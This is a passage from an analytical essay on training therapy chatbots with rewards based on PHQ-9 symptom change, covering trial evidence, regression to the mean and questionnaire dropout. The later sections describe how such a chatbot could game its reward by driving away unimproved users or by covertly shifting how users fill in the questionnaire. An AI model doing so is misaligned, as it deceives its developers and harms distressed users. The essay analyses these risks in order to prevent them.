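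This calculation does not identify causes. With a retest correlation of 0.84, noise in the questionnaire would explain only about 0.65 of the 1.69 points. The rest could come from people recovering from an unusually bad period, or the texts could have helped people more if they were more severely depressed. The 2.76 points aren't free of regression to the mean either. If most people answered the advertisement during a bad month, the whole sample would tend to improve, and comparing its subgroups would not reveal that.

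The line gives a fairer standard for judging the woman in the example. The average StayWell participant with a starting score of 16 would see it fall by about 4.8 points, so her six-point drop is only 1.2 points larger. For those who started at 19 or above, scores would fall by at least six points on average, which NHS England counts as reliable improvement whatever the cause.

It also reduces the algorithm's lead in the trial. People in its group happened to start about 0.6 points higher than the others. At 0.415 points of improvement per extra starting point, this accounts for about half of their 0.48-point advantage over the mood-question group. The three groups' final scores were almost identical, between 8.25 and 8.39.

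### How much chatbots add

StayWell sent prewritten tips, so its results are weak evidence about a program that can hold a conversation. The first widely noticed randomized trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Dartmouth College's Therabot. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating fell more among people who used Therabot than among people on a waiting list.

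Two much larger trials followed. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with a conversational AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. On the PHQ-9, students with the chatbot improved 1.99 points more than those on the waiting list (95% interval 1.35 to 2.63). On the GAD-7, they improved 2.15 points more than the waiting list and 2.17 points more than group therapy.

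Group therapy therefore did no better for anxiety than waiting. The students in group therapy also knew they were getting treatment, so it is harder to attribute the chatbot's whole benefit to hope. The result also suggests that this particular therapy was a weak comparison. Shoshani and colleagues are cautious about replacing therapists. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* quotes their view that such a tool probably works best alongside other care or as an early intervention.

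In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) studied 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild distress. Half got free access to Mindsurf, an app with a conversational agent, a mood diary and guided exercises, and the others got access six months later. During those six months, women with access scored 1.5 to 1.6 points lower on the PHQ-8 than the control group. Half of those with access scored 10 or more, compared with 62% of the control group.

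The researchers did not give the PHQ-8 before the trial began, only a four-item screening form, so nobody can say how far scores fell in either group. Comparing the groups' later scores is still enough to estimate the effect, because random assignment made the groups alike at the start.

Angelucci and colleagues also checked whether the women were answering to please them. They told a random subset what result they expected, and this did not increase the measured benefit. The benefit was also no larger among women more inclined to give socially desirable answers. These checks make politeness an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out that getting a treatment made the women more hopeful. The app also made the women more likely to see a therapist, although the researchers calculate that this explains little of the improvement.

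A US trial of a maternal health chatbot found no benefit, according to a summary by Yesil (2026), *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*. The 400 participants, pregnant women and new parents from ethnic minorities, received either the chatbot or a children's book every month. After a year, the chatbot group scored 0.23 points lower than the book group on the PHQ-9, with an interval from 1.05 points lower to 0.59 higher, and 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7.

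The chatbot was probably Rosie, because a trial registry entry, Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot*, lists the same number of participants and similar eligibility rules. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers* describes an app that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development, not one that provides therapy. Its users may also have had few depressive symptoms to reduce, since the trial did not require any. In *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, a pilot with 28 mothers, the average starting PHQ-9 score was below 4 in both groups.

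The pilot also shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Anxiety in the chatbot group fell by 2.00 points, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.02). But it also fell by 1.46 points in the control group, whose members were in a book club, and the difference between the groups was far from significant (p = 0.65). A developer who looked only at the chatbot's users would have credited the chatbot with the full 2-point drop.

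The best control for expectation comes from a Japanese study, *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*. So, Sekizawa and colleagues assigned 1,187 adults to a six-week online CBT course with AI feedback, the same course without it, or a waiting list. People on both versions of the course heard only that it used "the latest technology". An animated character responded to what they wrote with sympathy or advice in the AI version, and with phrases like "Uh-huh" in the other. The AI feedback raised weekly participation, but average PHQ-9 scores did not differ significantly between the groups after seven weeks or at the three-month follow-up. The AI was fairly limited and drew on a collection of earlier users' entries, so a modern language model might do better.

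Reviews that pool the trials have found a wide range of effects. The newest, of 20 trials of generative AI, found a small effect on depression and no significant effect on anxiety, as Yesil reports in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (2026). Reviews with different criteria for including trials found larger effects on depression. They include *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (10 trials), *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* by Huang, Li and colleagues (11 trials), and *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (27 trials). The last column below converts their results into PHQ-9 points, again using a standard deviation of 5.8.

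| Trials pooled | Benefit for depression, in standard deviations | 95% interval | PHQ-9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, generative AI | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.41 | 1.2 |
| 10, AI-based CBT chatbots | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.62 | 2.3 |
| 11, AI chatbots, PHQ-9 only | 0.46 | −0.10 to 1.02 | 2.7 |
| 27, CBT-oriented chatbots | 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 3.2 |

The largest estimate was rated low-certainty because many of its trials had a high risk of bias and their results varied a lot. The smallest estimate, from 20 trials of generative AI, is also uncertain, because only two of those trials had a low risk of bias and a more cautious calculation gave an interval that included zero.

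The choice of control group probably explains some of the variation. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with students, found a benefit of 0.41 standard deviations over controls who got little or nothing. In two comparisons with another conversational program, the estimate slightly favoured the other program, but two comparisons are far too few to draw a conclusion.

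A reasonable guess is that a chatbot treating people with symptoms lowers their scores by one to two points more than a waiting list does. If people would improve by about 2.66 points anyway, as StayWell's control group did, a chatbot with a true effect of two points would show an average fall of about 4.7 points. The chatbot would have caused somewhat over 40% of that fall, or about 30% of the total fall if its true effect were 1.2 points. These shares are rough, because the populations differ and the daily mood question may have helped StayWell's control group. They can't be estimated at all from a study without a control arm, such as the one of Ash's users.

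### When the starting score misleads training

Improvement without help interferes with training on symptom change because it varies from user to user, and the starting score predicts some of the variation. If every user improved by 2.66 points without help, the reference value b, which the program subtracts from each reward, would rise by 2.66 and cancel out the improvement.

A developer can subtract the predicted improvement from each user's reward. The program then compares the woman with people who also started at 16, rather than with the average user. Those people should fall by about 4.8, so her reward drops from 6 to 1.2. Another user who went from 6 to 3 has a raw reward of 3, but people who start at 6 should fall by about 0.6, so his adjusted reward is 2.4, which is higher than hers.

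Like subtracting b, this adjustment introduces no bias in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the starting score is fixed before the chatbot writes anything. Even a badly wrong prediction would do no harm on average, and a good one reduces the noise. With StayWell's figures, the standard deviation drops from 4.9 to about 4.2 points, so detecting a half-point difference between two policies takes about 1,100 completed follow-ups per policy instead of 1,500.

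That helps, but only if the policies are compared on similar users. Suppose a developer gives version A to patients at a clinic, whose usual scores average 16, and version B to people from an app store, whose usual scores average 10. Neither version helps anyone, and both averages stay the same. If the developer predicts later scores with a slope of 0.84 around the overall average of 13, the clinic patients should drop to 15.5 and the app store users should rise to 10.5. The clinic patients therefore end up half a point worse than predicted and the app store users half a point better, so version A looks about a point worse than version B. That gap is as large as the entire benefit of some chatbots.

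Raw change would have given the right answer here, because each group regresses towards its own average rather than towards 13. In other cases only the adjustment does. The developer usually can't tell from the scores which case applies. Randomly assigning users to versions avoids the problem, because the groups then have nearly the same usual scores.

Bias is a more serious risk when the developer uses the scores to select conversations. A simple way to train a chatbot is to have it imitate the conversations of the users who improved most. Suppose the developer keeps the conversations of everyone whose score fell by at least six points. If the changes in score in StayWell roughly followed a bell curve, about 38% of the people who started at 10 or more would qualify, compared with 6% or fewer of the others. The people who started at 10 or more made up 58% of the sample, but they would supply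 about 90% of the training conversations.

The model would then learn mostly from conversations with severely depressed people. This might do little harm if the model always knew how depressed a user was and the replies it learned from had depended only on that. But if those replies were written by therapists who had seen the starting scores, the model could learn how they talk to severely depressed people and talk that way to everyone.

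A reward model trained on raw change can make a similar mistake. Suppose the chatbot talks to equal numbers of users from StayWell's two subgroups, and asks "Have you felt hopeless every day this week?" in 80% of conversations with the more depressed users and 20% of conversations with the less depressed users. Suppose also that the question has no effect on anyone.

| What the reward model learns to predict | With the question | Without it | How the question looks |
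|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in score | 3.7 | 1.3 | Helpful, by 2.4 points |
| Later score | 9.6 | 6.2 | Harmful, by 3.4 points |
| Later score minus 0.585 × starting score | 1.8 | 1.8 | No effect |

The question gets 2.4 points of credit only because the chatbot asked it more often of people who were going to improve more anyway. A chatbot trained on this reward model would learn to ask everyone about hopelessness. It might also learn to steer conversations towards users' worst symptoms, because a conversation that sounds severe predicts a large fall in score. Rewarding low later scores would instead teach the chatbot to steer conversations away from those symptoms. Subtracting the right share of the starting score removes both errors in this example, but only because the starting score reflects every relevant difference between the two kinds of user. It would not help if the chatbot asked the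 question more often of people who had just begun taking antidepressants.

The adjustment should also use only what the developer knew before the first reply. A score from week two would predict the final score better, but it may already reflect the chatbot's effect. If the first conversations lowered a user's score by three points, and the developer rewarded only improvement beyond what her week-two score predicted, those conversations would lose most of the credit for that drop.

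## What happens when users stop answering

A developer can't calculate a user's symptom change without a second questionnaire, and many users never return one. Suppose the woman who started with a PHQ-9 score of 16 stops opening the app in week four. She may feel well enough to stop using it, or she may have decided it wasn't helping. The chatbot should get a large reward in the first case and little or none in the second, but the developer can't tell from a missing questionnaire which one happened.

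### Three kinds of missing answers

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether an answer is missing. Let A be 1 if a user returns the later form and 0 if she doesn't. Let X be everything the developer already knows about her, such as her age and starting score, and let Y be her symptom change, whether or not she reports it.

| Kind | Chance that A = 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|
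| Missing completely at random | The same for everyone | A server fault deletes every tenth form |
| Missing at random | Depends on X, but not on Y among users with the same X | Young users forget the form more often, whether or not they have improved |
| Missing not at random | Depends on Y, even among users with the same X | Users who feel no better don't bother with the form |

The server fault loses some of the developer's data but doesn't distort the average. Young users forgetting to answer can distort it, but the developer can correct for this by giving more weight to the young users who did answer. The developer can't correct the average this way when whether a user answers depends on the score Y itself, because working out how far off the average is would require the missing scores.

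People who leave a therapy app probably belong mostly in the last row. In *Reasons for non-participation and dropout in a longitudinal study*, psychiatric outpatients who had declined or left a study of a support app commonly cited low motivation, problems with the app, lack of interest and health complaints. Low motivation and lack of interest can be symptoms of depression (the PHQ-9 includes questions about tiredness and loss of interest), so depression itself can keep someone from returning the questionnaire.

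People also leave because they are better. The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, by a consultant to Ash's maker, interprets the data on Ash as showing that users left once they had improved. The two kinds of leaver bias the average in opposite directions. These biases might cancel out, but we can't tell from the returned forms.

### The Ash users who stayed

The study of Ash's users shows how hard it is to interpret an average when many forms are missing. Hull and colleagues first called their paper *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression and Anxiety*. The revised version, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), calls the study a pilot and concludes more modestly that the chatbot "appears feasible, engaging, and acceptable". Hull and colleagues recruited participants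 through advertisements on Meta's platforms between May and September 2025.

| | People |
|---|---|
| Records reviewed | 1,808 |
| Possibly fraudulent | 563 |
| Declined to take part | 344 |
| Technical problems | 56 |
| Did not meet the inclusion criteria | 540 |
| Analysed | 305 |
| Answered in week 6 | 218 |
| Answered in week 10 | 160 |

Most of the people in this table who were lost before the analysis did not drop out in the usual sense. The possibly fraudulent records came from people who failed an attention check, finished the first form implausibly fast or gave no real goal for using Ash, among other warning signs. The 540 are harder to interpret because Hull and colleagues report only one total for everyone who failed any of the inclusion criteria: a starting score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7, no signs of needing more intensive care, and at least one follow-up form.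 The follow-up requirement matters most here because it removes anyone who tried Ash, found it useless and never answered again.

The average PHQ-9 score fell by 5.3 points, from 15.5 at the start to 10.2 in week 10, but the first average covers all 305 participants and the second only the 160 who answered. In weeks 7 to 10, 43% of participants had a session with Ash (54% in a later revision, which analyses 299 people). The study had no control arm, so it can't show whether Ash caused the improvement. It also can't show how much the whole group improved, because 145 people did not answer in week 10.

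If those 145 people had not changed at all, the average fall would have been

5.3 × 160/305 = 2.8 points.

If all 540 excluded people had also qualified, used Ash and left without improving, the average improvement would have been 5.3 × 160/845 = 1.0 point. That is surely too pessimistic, since many of the 540 probably had low scores at the start.

In the StayWell trial of text messages, people who started with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more improved by 4.45 points without a chatbot. The improvement in the Ash study was 5.3 points, or 0.85 more, but the two results are only roughly comparable. The Ash study used the PHQ-9 and lasted ten weeks, while StayWell used the PHQ-8 and lasted 60 days. People with PHQ-9 scores below 10 could also enter the Ash study because of anxiety.

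The response rates differ even more. In StayWell, 949 of 1,121 people (85%) filled in the later form, although this leaves out 54 who had texted "Stop". If everyone who didn't answer had stayed the same, and StayWell's more depressed participants answered as often as the rest, StayWell's fall would shrink to about 3.8 points and Ash's to 2.8. Which treatment looks better therefore depends on how the people who didn't answer were doing.

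Some of Ash's results depend less on the people who stopped answering. By week 6, only five of the 218 people who answered (2.3%) had got worse on the PHQ-9. Hull and colleagues compare this with the 12% reported for people on waiting lists. For the rate among all 305 to reach 12%, about 32 of the 87 people who didn't answer would have to have got worse, which seems unlikely. This calculation can't include the people the researchers excluded for never returning a follow-up form.

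### Checking for bias in the missing forms

Hull and colleagues found no significant difference between people who didn't answer and the others, either in their starting scores or in the last scores they had reported. In the paper's latest revision, each additional point on a person's last PHQ-9 multiplied the odds of not answering by 1.07, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.18. For someone whose last score was five points higher, the odds would be about 1.4 times as high, but anything from 13% lower to 2.3 times as high is compatible with the data. This comparison therefore can't rule out a sizable difference. It also can't detect people who seemed fine in week 4, got worse in week 5 and then stopped answering.

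The researchers seem to have taken dropout more seriously over time. They first grouped participants by how their symptoms developed, using a method that assumes answers are missing at random. In the latest revision, they rejected that assumption because people might have left because they weren't improving. The model based on it fitted the data best by their main criterion, but a good fit to the reported scores can't show what the missing scores would have been. The share of participants classed as non-responders, meaning people who improved little or not at all, rose from 48.2% to 57.2%. The new treatment of dropout may explain only part of this rise, because the revision also added follow-ups at six and twelve months.

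Those later follow-ups give indirect evidence about people who stopped answering. In the revision, 159 people answered in week 10 and 197 at six months, so at least 38 of the six-month respondents had skipped week 10. The average score was 10.2 in week 10 and 9.8 at six months. If all 159 earlier respondents answered again with the same average, the other 38 averaged about 8, which is better than the people who had answered on time. This is mildly reassuring, but the 38 had several more months to recover, and we don't know how they felt in week 10.

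Other figures for Ash don't show how many users dropped out. In slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, Slingshot AI reports that 72% of users became less lonely over ten weeks, but doesn't say how many answered. If the 72% is a share of the 160 people who answered in week 10, it represents 115 people, or 38% of the 305. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a four-week study of Ash, included only people who had completed both the starting and the final questionnaire.

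### How many people leave

Dropout is lower in most trials than in the Ash study. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 randomized trials of mental health chatbots. On average, 21.8% of the people given a chatbot did not complete the assessment at the end of treatment. The figure was 18.1% in trials of up to eight weeks and 26.6% in longer ones. The search for trials ended in June 2022, so most of these chatbots predate those built on large language models.

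Reviews of mental health apps give similar figures. Liu, Torous and colleagues (2025) found in *Uptake, Adherence, and Attrition in Clinical Trials of Depression and Anxiety Apps* that, across 79 trials, 18% of participants were missing at the end of treatment and 28% at later follow-ups. HCPLive (2025) reports that they compare this with about 17% in trials of face-to-face therapy. So app trials do not lose an unusually large share of participants.

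People who get the app do seem to leave more often than people in the comparison group. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* covers 169 trials and gives average dropout rates of 28.0% and 23.7%. Jabir and colleagues estimate that the odds of leaving were 22% higher with a chatbot in short trials, which could be chance, and 33% higher in longer ones. (They label the underlying figures log odds ratios but treat 1 as no difference, which makes sense only for ordinary odds ratios.)

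Trials probably overstate how many completed questionnaires a chatbot would get for training in everyday use, because researchers recruit people who agree to be followed up, then remind them and often pay them.

A chatbot's design may also affect who stays in treatment. Huang and colleagues found that more people completed treatment when chatbots responded to emotions, gave structured feedback and interacted often. These features were less consistently linked to depression scores. Changes to a chatbot, whether made by a developer or through training, could therefore affect how many people stay without affecting how many get better.

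### How dropout can raise the reward

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot. Half of them improve by six points and half don't improve at all, so the true average is 3. Among those who improve, 60% return the later form. Among the others, 20% do. The developer receives 30 forms showing a six-point improvement and ten showing none, which gives an average of

(30 × 6 + 10 × 0) / 40 = 4.5.

Now suppose a new version of the chatbot is curt with people who report no progress, and half of the ten unimproved people who would have answered leave in annoyance. The average rises to

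(30 × 6 + 5 × 0) / 35 = 5.14,

although the new version hasn't helped anyone. The gain of 0.64 points is larger than the half-point difference between versions that a developer might hope to detect with 1,500 follow-ups each. Rudeness isn't the only way to get it. A chatbot that advised unimproved users to see a human therapist might lose just as many of them, and its average would rise in the same way even if the advice was right.

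The incentive to drive away users who haven't improved remains even if most of those who stop answering have recovered. Suppose that 20% of the users who improve return the form, and 60% of the others do. The average from the returned forms is then 1.5, which is too low instead of too high. Driving away half of the unimproved users who would have answered still raises it to 2.4.

In training, the problem comes partly from the reference value b. If the program skips users without a second form, it in effect replaces R − b with

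A × (R − b).

With b at 4.5, a user who answers but hasn't improved counts as −4.5, and one who leaves counts as 0. Training therefore penalises replies that keep unimproved users answering, but not replies that drive them away. Subtracting b does no harm when everybody answers, but the program subtracts it only for users who answer, and the chatbot can influence which users do.

Randomized trials are much less exposed to this distortion. Suppose the dropout rate is 4.3 percentage points higher in an app group than in its comparison group, as in the review of 169 trials, and none of the extra dropouts had improved. If the app group's true average improvement is 3 points and its other dropouts are typical of the group, the observed average will be about 3.2. That 0.2-point error doesn't matter much when a chatbot's benefit is one or two points, but it could easily hide the difference between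 successive versions of a chatbot.

### Repairing the average

Several repairs are available, and they perform very differently when the chatbot can influence who answers.

| Method | Average before | Average after the chatbot drives five people away |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Use only the returned forms | 4.5 | 5.14 |
| Count missing forms as no change | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Weight by the true chance of answering | 3.0 | 3.0 |
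| Weight by a chance estimated from early hope | 4.05 | 4.68 |
| Trace a random sample, all of whom reply | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Counting a missing form as no change is easy, and it removes the reward for driving away people who haven't improved, because they count as zero whether or not they answer. But the chatbot can get a higher reward by persuading people who have improved to fill in the form. If their response rate rises from 60% to 80%, the average goes from 1.8 to 2.4. A developer can reduce this incentive by having a separate program send everyone the same reminders, though users may still be more willing to answer if they like the chatbot.

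The method also fails for people who get worse. Someone whose symptom score rises by six points lowers the total reward by six if she answers and by nothing if she leaves, so training still rewards the chatbot for losing her. If the developer counted every missing form as a deterioration of, say, four points, an unimproved user who returned the form would add four points more to the total than one who didn't. Training would then also reward the chatbot for keeping recovered users who would be better off leaving.

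#### Weighting the answers

Inverse-probability weighting gives each answer a weight of 1 divided by that person's chance of answering. In the example, each improved person who answers gets a weight of 1/0.6 = 1.67 and each unimproved person 1/0.2 = 5. The 30 improved people then count as 50, as do the ten unimproved people, so the average is 3. If five of the ten leave, the chance of answering in that group drops to 10%, their weights double to 10, and the average is still 3.

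The developer can't do this in practice, because it requires knowing who has improved among the people who didn't answer. The weights have to come from something known about everyone. Suppose the developer uses how hopeful people felt after the first week, and 40 of the 50 who will improve felt hopeful, compared with ten of the other 50. Of the 50 hopeful people, 26 answer, with an average improvement of 5.54. Of the rest, 14 answer, with an average of 2.57. Weighting the two groups equally gives

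(5.54 + 2.57) / 2 = 4.05.

This weighting corrects less than a third of the error and barely reduces the chatbot's incentive to drive away people who haven't improved. If the chatbot drives away half of the unimproved people who would have answered in each group, the weighted average rises by 0.63 points to 4.68, compared with a rise of 0.64 points without weighting. Hope predicts who will improve, but it doesn't indicate whether the chatbot has annoyed someone.

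Weighting works only if answers are missing at random after accounting for the predictors, and if every user has some chance of answering. Good predictors are also scarce, and Jabir and colleagues found no participant characteristic that reliably predicted dropout. App use is an obvious candidate, but it relates to improvement differently in different groups. In the latest analysis of Ash's users, heavier use went with greater improvement among people who were improving, and with less improvement among those who weren't responding to treatment. A week of little use could therefore be a good or a bad sign, depending on the user's group, which the developer can't identify without the user's symptom scores.

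A developer could also estimate the missing scores from what people write. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) trains models to do this using data from 3,953 Ash users who completed the PHQ-9 before their first conversation and exchanged at least ten messages with the chatbot in their first week. Such estimates could fill in scores for people who keep talking to Ash but ignore the form. To use them in week 6, a developer has to assume that people's words relate to their scores in the same way as in week 1, and that this is also true of people who never fill in forms. The models can't estimate scores for people who have left the app, because they no longer write anything.

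#### Working with a range

A developer who doesn't want to guess can calculate the highest and lowest averages that the missing forms allow. In the example, 40% of users answered with an average of 4.5. If the missing 60% have an average of m, the true average is

0.4 × 4.5 + 0.6 × m = 1.8 + 0.6 × m.

If everyone started at 16, m could range from −11, if all the missing people rose to 27, to 16, if they all dropped to zero. The true average improvement would then lie between −4.8 and 11.4, a range too wide to be useful. Assuming that the missing people improved by zero to six points on average narrows the range to 1.8 to 5.4, but this assumes that they didn't get worse on average.

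The width of the range is the share of missing forms multiplied by the gap between the lowest and highest plausible scores. With 18% missing, as in a typical app trial, and the same limits of zero and six, the range is 1.1 points wide. That may be narrow enough to tell whether a chatbot works, but it is too wide to choose between two similar versions. For training, the developer would have to pick one number from the range. The cautious choice is the lower end, which, with a lower limit of zero, means counting every missing form as no change.

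#### Paying people to answer outside the app

The most direct repair is to find the missing people and ask them. In the example, 60 people haven't answered, of whom 20 improved. The developer could pick 12 of the 60 at random and have someone unconnected with the chatbot phone them and offer payment. On average, four of the 12 will have improved by six points and eight won't have improved, so their average is 2. Combining both groups gives

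0.4 × 4.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.

If the chatbot drives away more people who haven't improved, they join the group the developer samples from. The result stays at 3, so driving them away doesn't raise the chatbot's reward.

This works only if nearly everyone in the sample replies. If 60% of those who improved and 20% of those who didn't answer again, the traced people who answer will average 3.6 and the combined estimate will be 3.96. Sending them the same form again could easily have this result. The developer also has to assume that people answer a caller as they would have answered the app, and that payment doesn't change what they report. The follow-up must also be quick, because a PHQ-9 completed in week nine no longer covers week six.

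StayWell shows that a high response rate is possible with modest effort. On day 61, participants got a text message with a link to a separate survey site, then a reminder if they hadn't answered after two weeks. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues paid $20 per completed survey, so 1,500 surveys for one version of a chatbot would cost $30,000. They still warn that losing some participants may have biased the results. The response rate was slightly lower among people whose tips came from the algorithm (83%) than among those who got only the mood question (86%).

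Payment can also attract people who want the money and not the treatment. StayWell rejected internet-based phone numbers, which the researchers associated with scammers, and used a test in its initial survey to screen out automated entries. A developer would need similar checks before the first conversation, because rejecting suspicious forms afterwards would create new gaps in the data.

Some people will refuse even then. But if the users who don't answer improved by between zero and six points on average, the range of possible averages for all users is 0.9 points wide when 85% return the form, compared with 3.6 points when only 40% do.

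## Could the model change the answers and not the symptoms?

Even if every user returned the second form, her score would depend both on how depressed she has been and on how she turns the past two weeks into ticks on a questionnaire. A chatbot that talks with her for six weeks can affect both:

reward = relief of symptoms + change in reporting.

The change in reporting is how many points her score drops only because she fills in the form differently. The developer wants to increase the relief, but the training program receives only the sum of the relief and the change in reporting.

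Even a small change in reporting can matter. If a chatbot lowers scores by one to two points more than a waiting list does, a user can match that whole benefit by ticking one box lower on two items, without feeling any better. Suppose version A of a chatbot relieves symptoms by two points and doesn't affect reporting, while version B relieves them by one point and changes reporting enough to lower the score by another 1.5. Version B gets the higher reward, 2.5 against 2, although it helps half as much.

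### Two paths from a reply to the reward

A reply can affect the reward along either of these paths:

- reply → symptoms → score → reward
- reply → way of answering → score → reward

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for diagrams like this. A system has an incentive to influence something if a path leads from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. By this test, a chatbot trained on symptom change has an incentive to influence how users answer as well as how they feel. This incentive is a property of the training set-up. The paper treats intent separately, as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour serves some objective.

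Training can teach a chatbot to change users' answers rather than their symptoms, without any intent in the model. If a chatbot happens to tell a few hundred users that everybody is tired in winter, and they later report slightly lower symptom scores, training could lead it to say such things to everyone, even if nothing in the model represents the questionnaire. This is called feedback gaming, which means getting better feedback by influencing the person who gives it, without providing what the feedback should measure.

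*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem in a virtual world. An agent earns points by collecting apples, but it can learn its reward only by reading the distance between two blocks, which it can pick up. An agent trained on this reading went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. An agent trained to imitate demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent chose each action by its immediate effect on advice stored in a block. It collected apples until it came close to the block, then picked it up. MONA has the same weakness as this third agent.

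Kumar and colleagues expect such tampering to be harder to avoid when an agent must use the feedback mechanism to do its task. In their example, an agent is less likely to influence a human supervisor by accident if it moves objects than if it has to talk to her. Therapy is an extreme case, because the patient gives the feedback and the task is to talk to her. Training only on conversations collected beforehand limits the problem, but it returns if the developer regularly retrains the chatbot on its own conversations.

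One possible remedy is to reward the chatbot only for its effect on the user's symptoms. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call something "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's beliefs. If a developer treated the user's way of answering the questionnaire as delicate, each reply would be scored on the symptoms that follow it, but as if she reported them the way she would have after some default reply, so the chatbot would earn nothing for changing how she answers.

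This requires separate estimates of how a reply affects symptoms and how it affects answers, but the three researchers note that experiments can't in general provide them for effects that unfold over more than one step. For instance, a reply may lead a user to see her tiredness as normal. She may then go out more, which relieves her depression, and she may also tick a lower box for the same level of tiredness. Randomly assigning users to replies reveals the total effect on the score, but collecting more PHQ-9 forms can't separate the change in her symptoms from the change in how she reports them.

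### How the answers could shift

People are unsure what the answer options mean, so a chatbot could influence which one they choose. *Evaluation of perinatal anxiety assessment measures*, an interview study of questionnaires used around childbirth, found that 73% of participants struggled to distinguish "not at all" from "several days" on the GAD-7 and its two-item version. One participant first took "several days" to mean about five, and a moment later three or four. In *The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) as a tool to screen for depression*, a study of people with multiple sclerosis, a respondent complained that neither "not at all" nor "several days" fits a symptom that occurs on one or two days.

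Someone with one or two bad days could honestly tick either "not at all" or the next option up. If her chatbot often says that everyone has the odd bad day, she may choose "not at all". If she did this on four items, her score would drop by four points.

Answers can also depend on how respondents read the instructions. Respondents should mark how often a problem has bothered them, not how often it occurred. HealthDay's *Misinterpretation of Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire Widespread* describes a study by Margarita Panayiotou and colleagues of 503 people recruited online and 349 people with depression. The researchers asked them how they would answer the sleep item if they overslept nearly every day and were comfortable with it. The answer that follows the instructions is "not at all", because the oversleeping doesn't bother them, but only 55% of the online group and 16% of the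 depressed group interpreted the item that way. The study used a slightly adapted PHQ-8, and Psychiatric News' *Are Patients Filling Out the PHQ Screener Correctly* notes that the findings need replication in other settings and languages.

Suppose a chatbot correctly explains the questionnaire's instructions in week three. A user who doesn't mind oversleeping, but scored the sleep item 3 at the start, scores it 0 at the end. The chatbot earns three points even though her sleep hasn't changed.

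Users may also want to please the chatbot. *Using routine outcome measures as clinical process tools* (Faija, Bee and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which decision makers in English therapy services worried that asking patients about symptoms over the telephone might lead them to report improvement. A user fond of a chatbot may feel similar pressure. Angelucci and colleagues found no sign of this in their Mexican app trial, but they didn't examine what happens when a developer trains an app on its users' scores.

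Some people are reluctant to admit distress. In *Cognitive testing of the PHQ-9 for depression screening*, several pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya hesitated to report tiredness, loss of interest or feeling bad about themselves, because that would have meant admitting to the interviewer and themselves that they had failed in their duties as wives and mothers. A chatbot that keeps praising a user for how well she copes might make it harder for her to report that she isn't coping.

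The timing of the form could also change the answers, because a user who has just had a warm conversation may remember the past two weeks more kindly than she would have that morning. Discounting would make this worse by giving more credit to the last replies before the form, where the effect is probably strongest. A developer can reduce the risk by sending forms on fixed dates and at times the chatbot can't influence.

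The chatbot shouldn't administer the questionnaire either. Faija and colleagues analysed 16 telephone sessions by 11 practitioners in English therapy services and found that the practitioners often changed the wording. One shortened an item about feeling bad about yourself, being a failure or letting your family down to "feeling bad about yourself", and offered "some days" and "most days" as answers, neither of which is on the form. The practitioners were probably trying to save time, but a chatbot trained on the answers could learn to use whichever wording produced the lowest scores.

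### When a changed answer is part of getting better

Therapy often tries to change how people judge their own experience. Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*, make this point about response shift, a change in how a person understands or applies a questionnaire's items. They distinguish three kinds:

| Kind | Example |
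|---|---|
| Recalibration | "Occasionally" sad comes to mean a different amount of sadness |
| Reprioritisation | Feeling disliked matters less to what the person counts as depression |
| Reconceptualisation | The person begins to see poor sleep as part of depression |

For some PHQ-9 items, a change in the user's judgement is what the therapist hopes for. The sixth item covers feeling like a failure. If a user stops treating every missed deadline as proof that she is a failure, she has fewer depressive thoughts and her score should fall, even if her working life is no different.

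Tiredness is a harder case. A user who learns that most people are worn out after a day with small children may stop worrying and feel better, or she may be just as exhausted as before and have learned not to mention it. We can't tell which from her answer alone.

Carroll and colleagues suggest one way to tell persuasion from covert influence, which is to ask whether the person knows that someone is trying to change her mind. A therapist who suggests looking at whether she judges her tiredness too harshly is persuading her openly, whereas a chatbot that makes remarks because they lowered earlier users' scores is influencing her covertly, even if every remark is true. But Carroll and colleagues warn that awareness is hard to measure, because people can be wrong about how a system affects them, and asking whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

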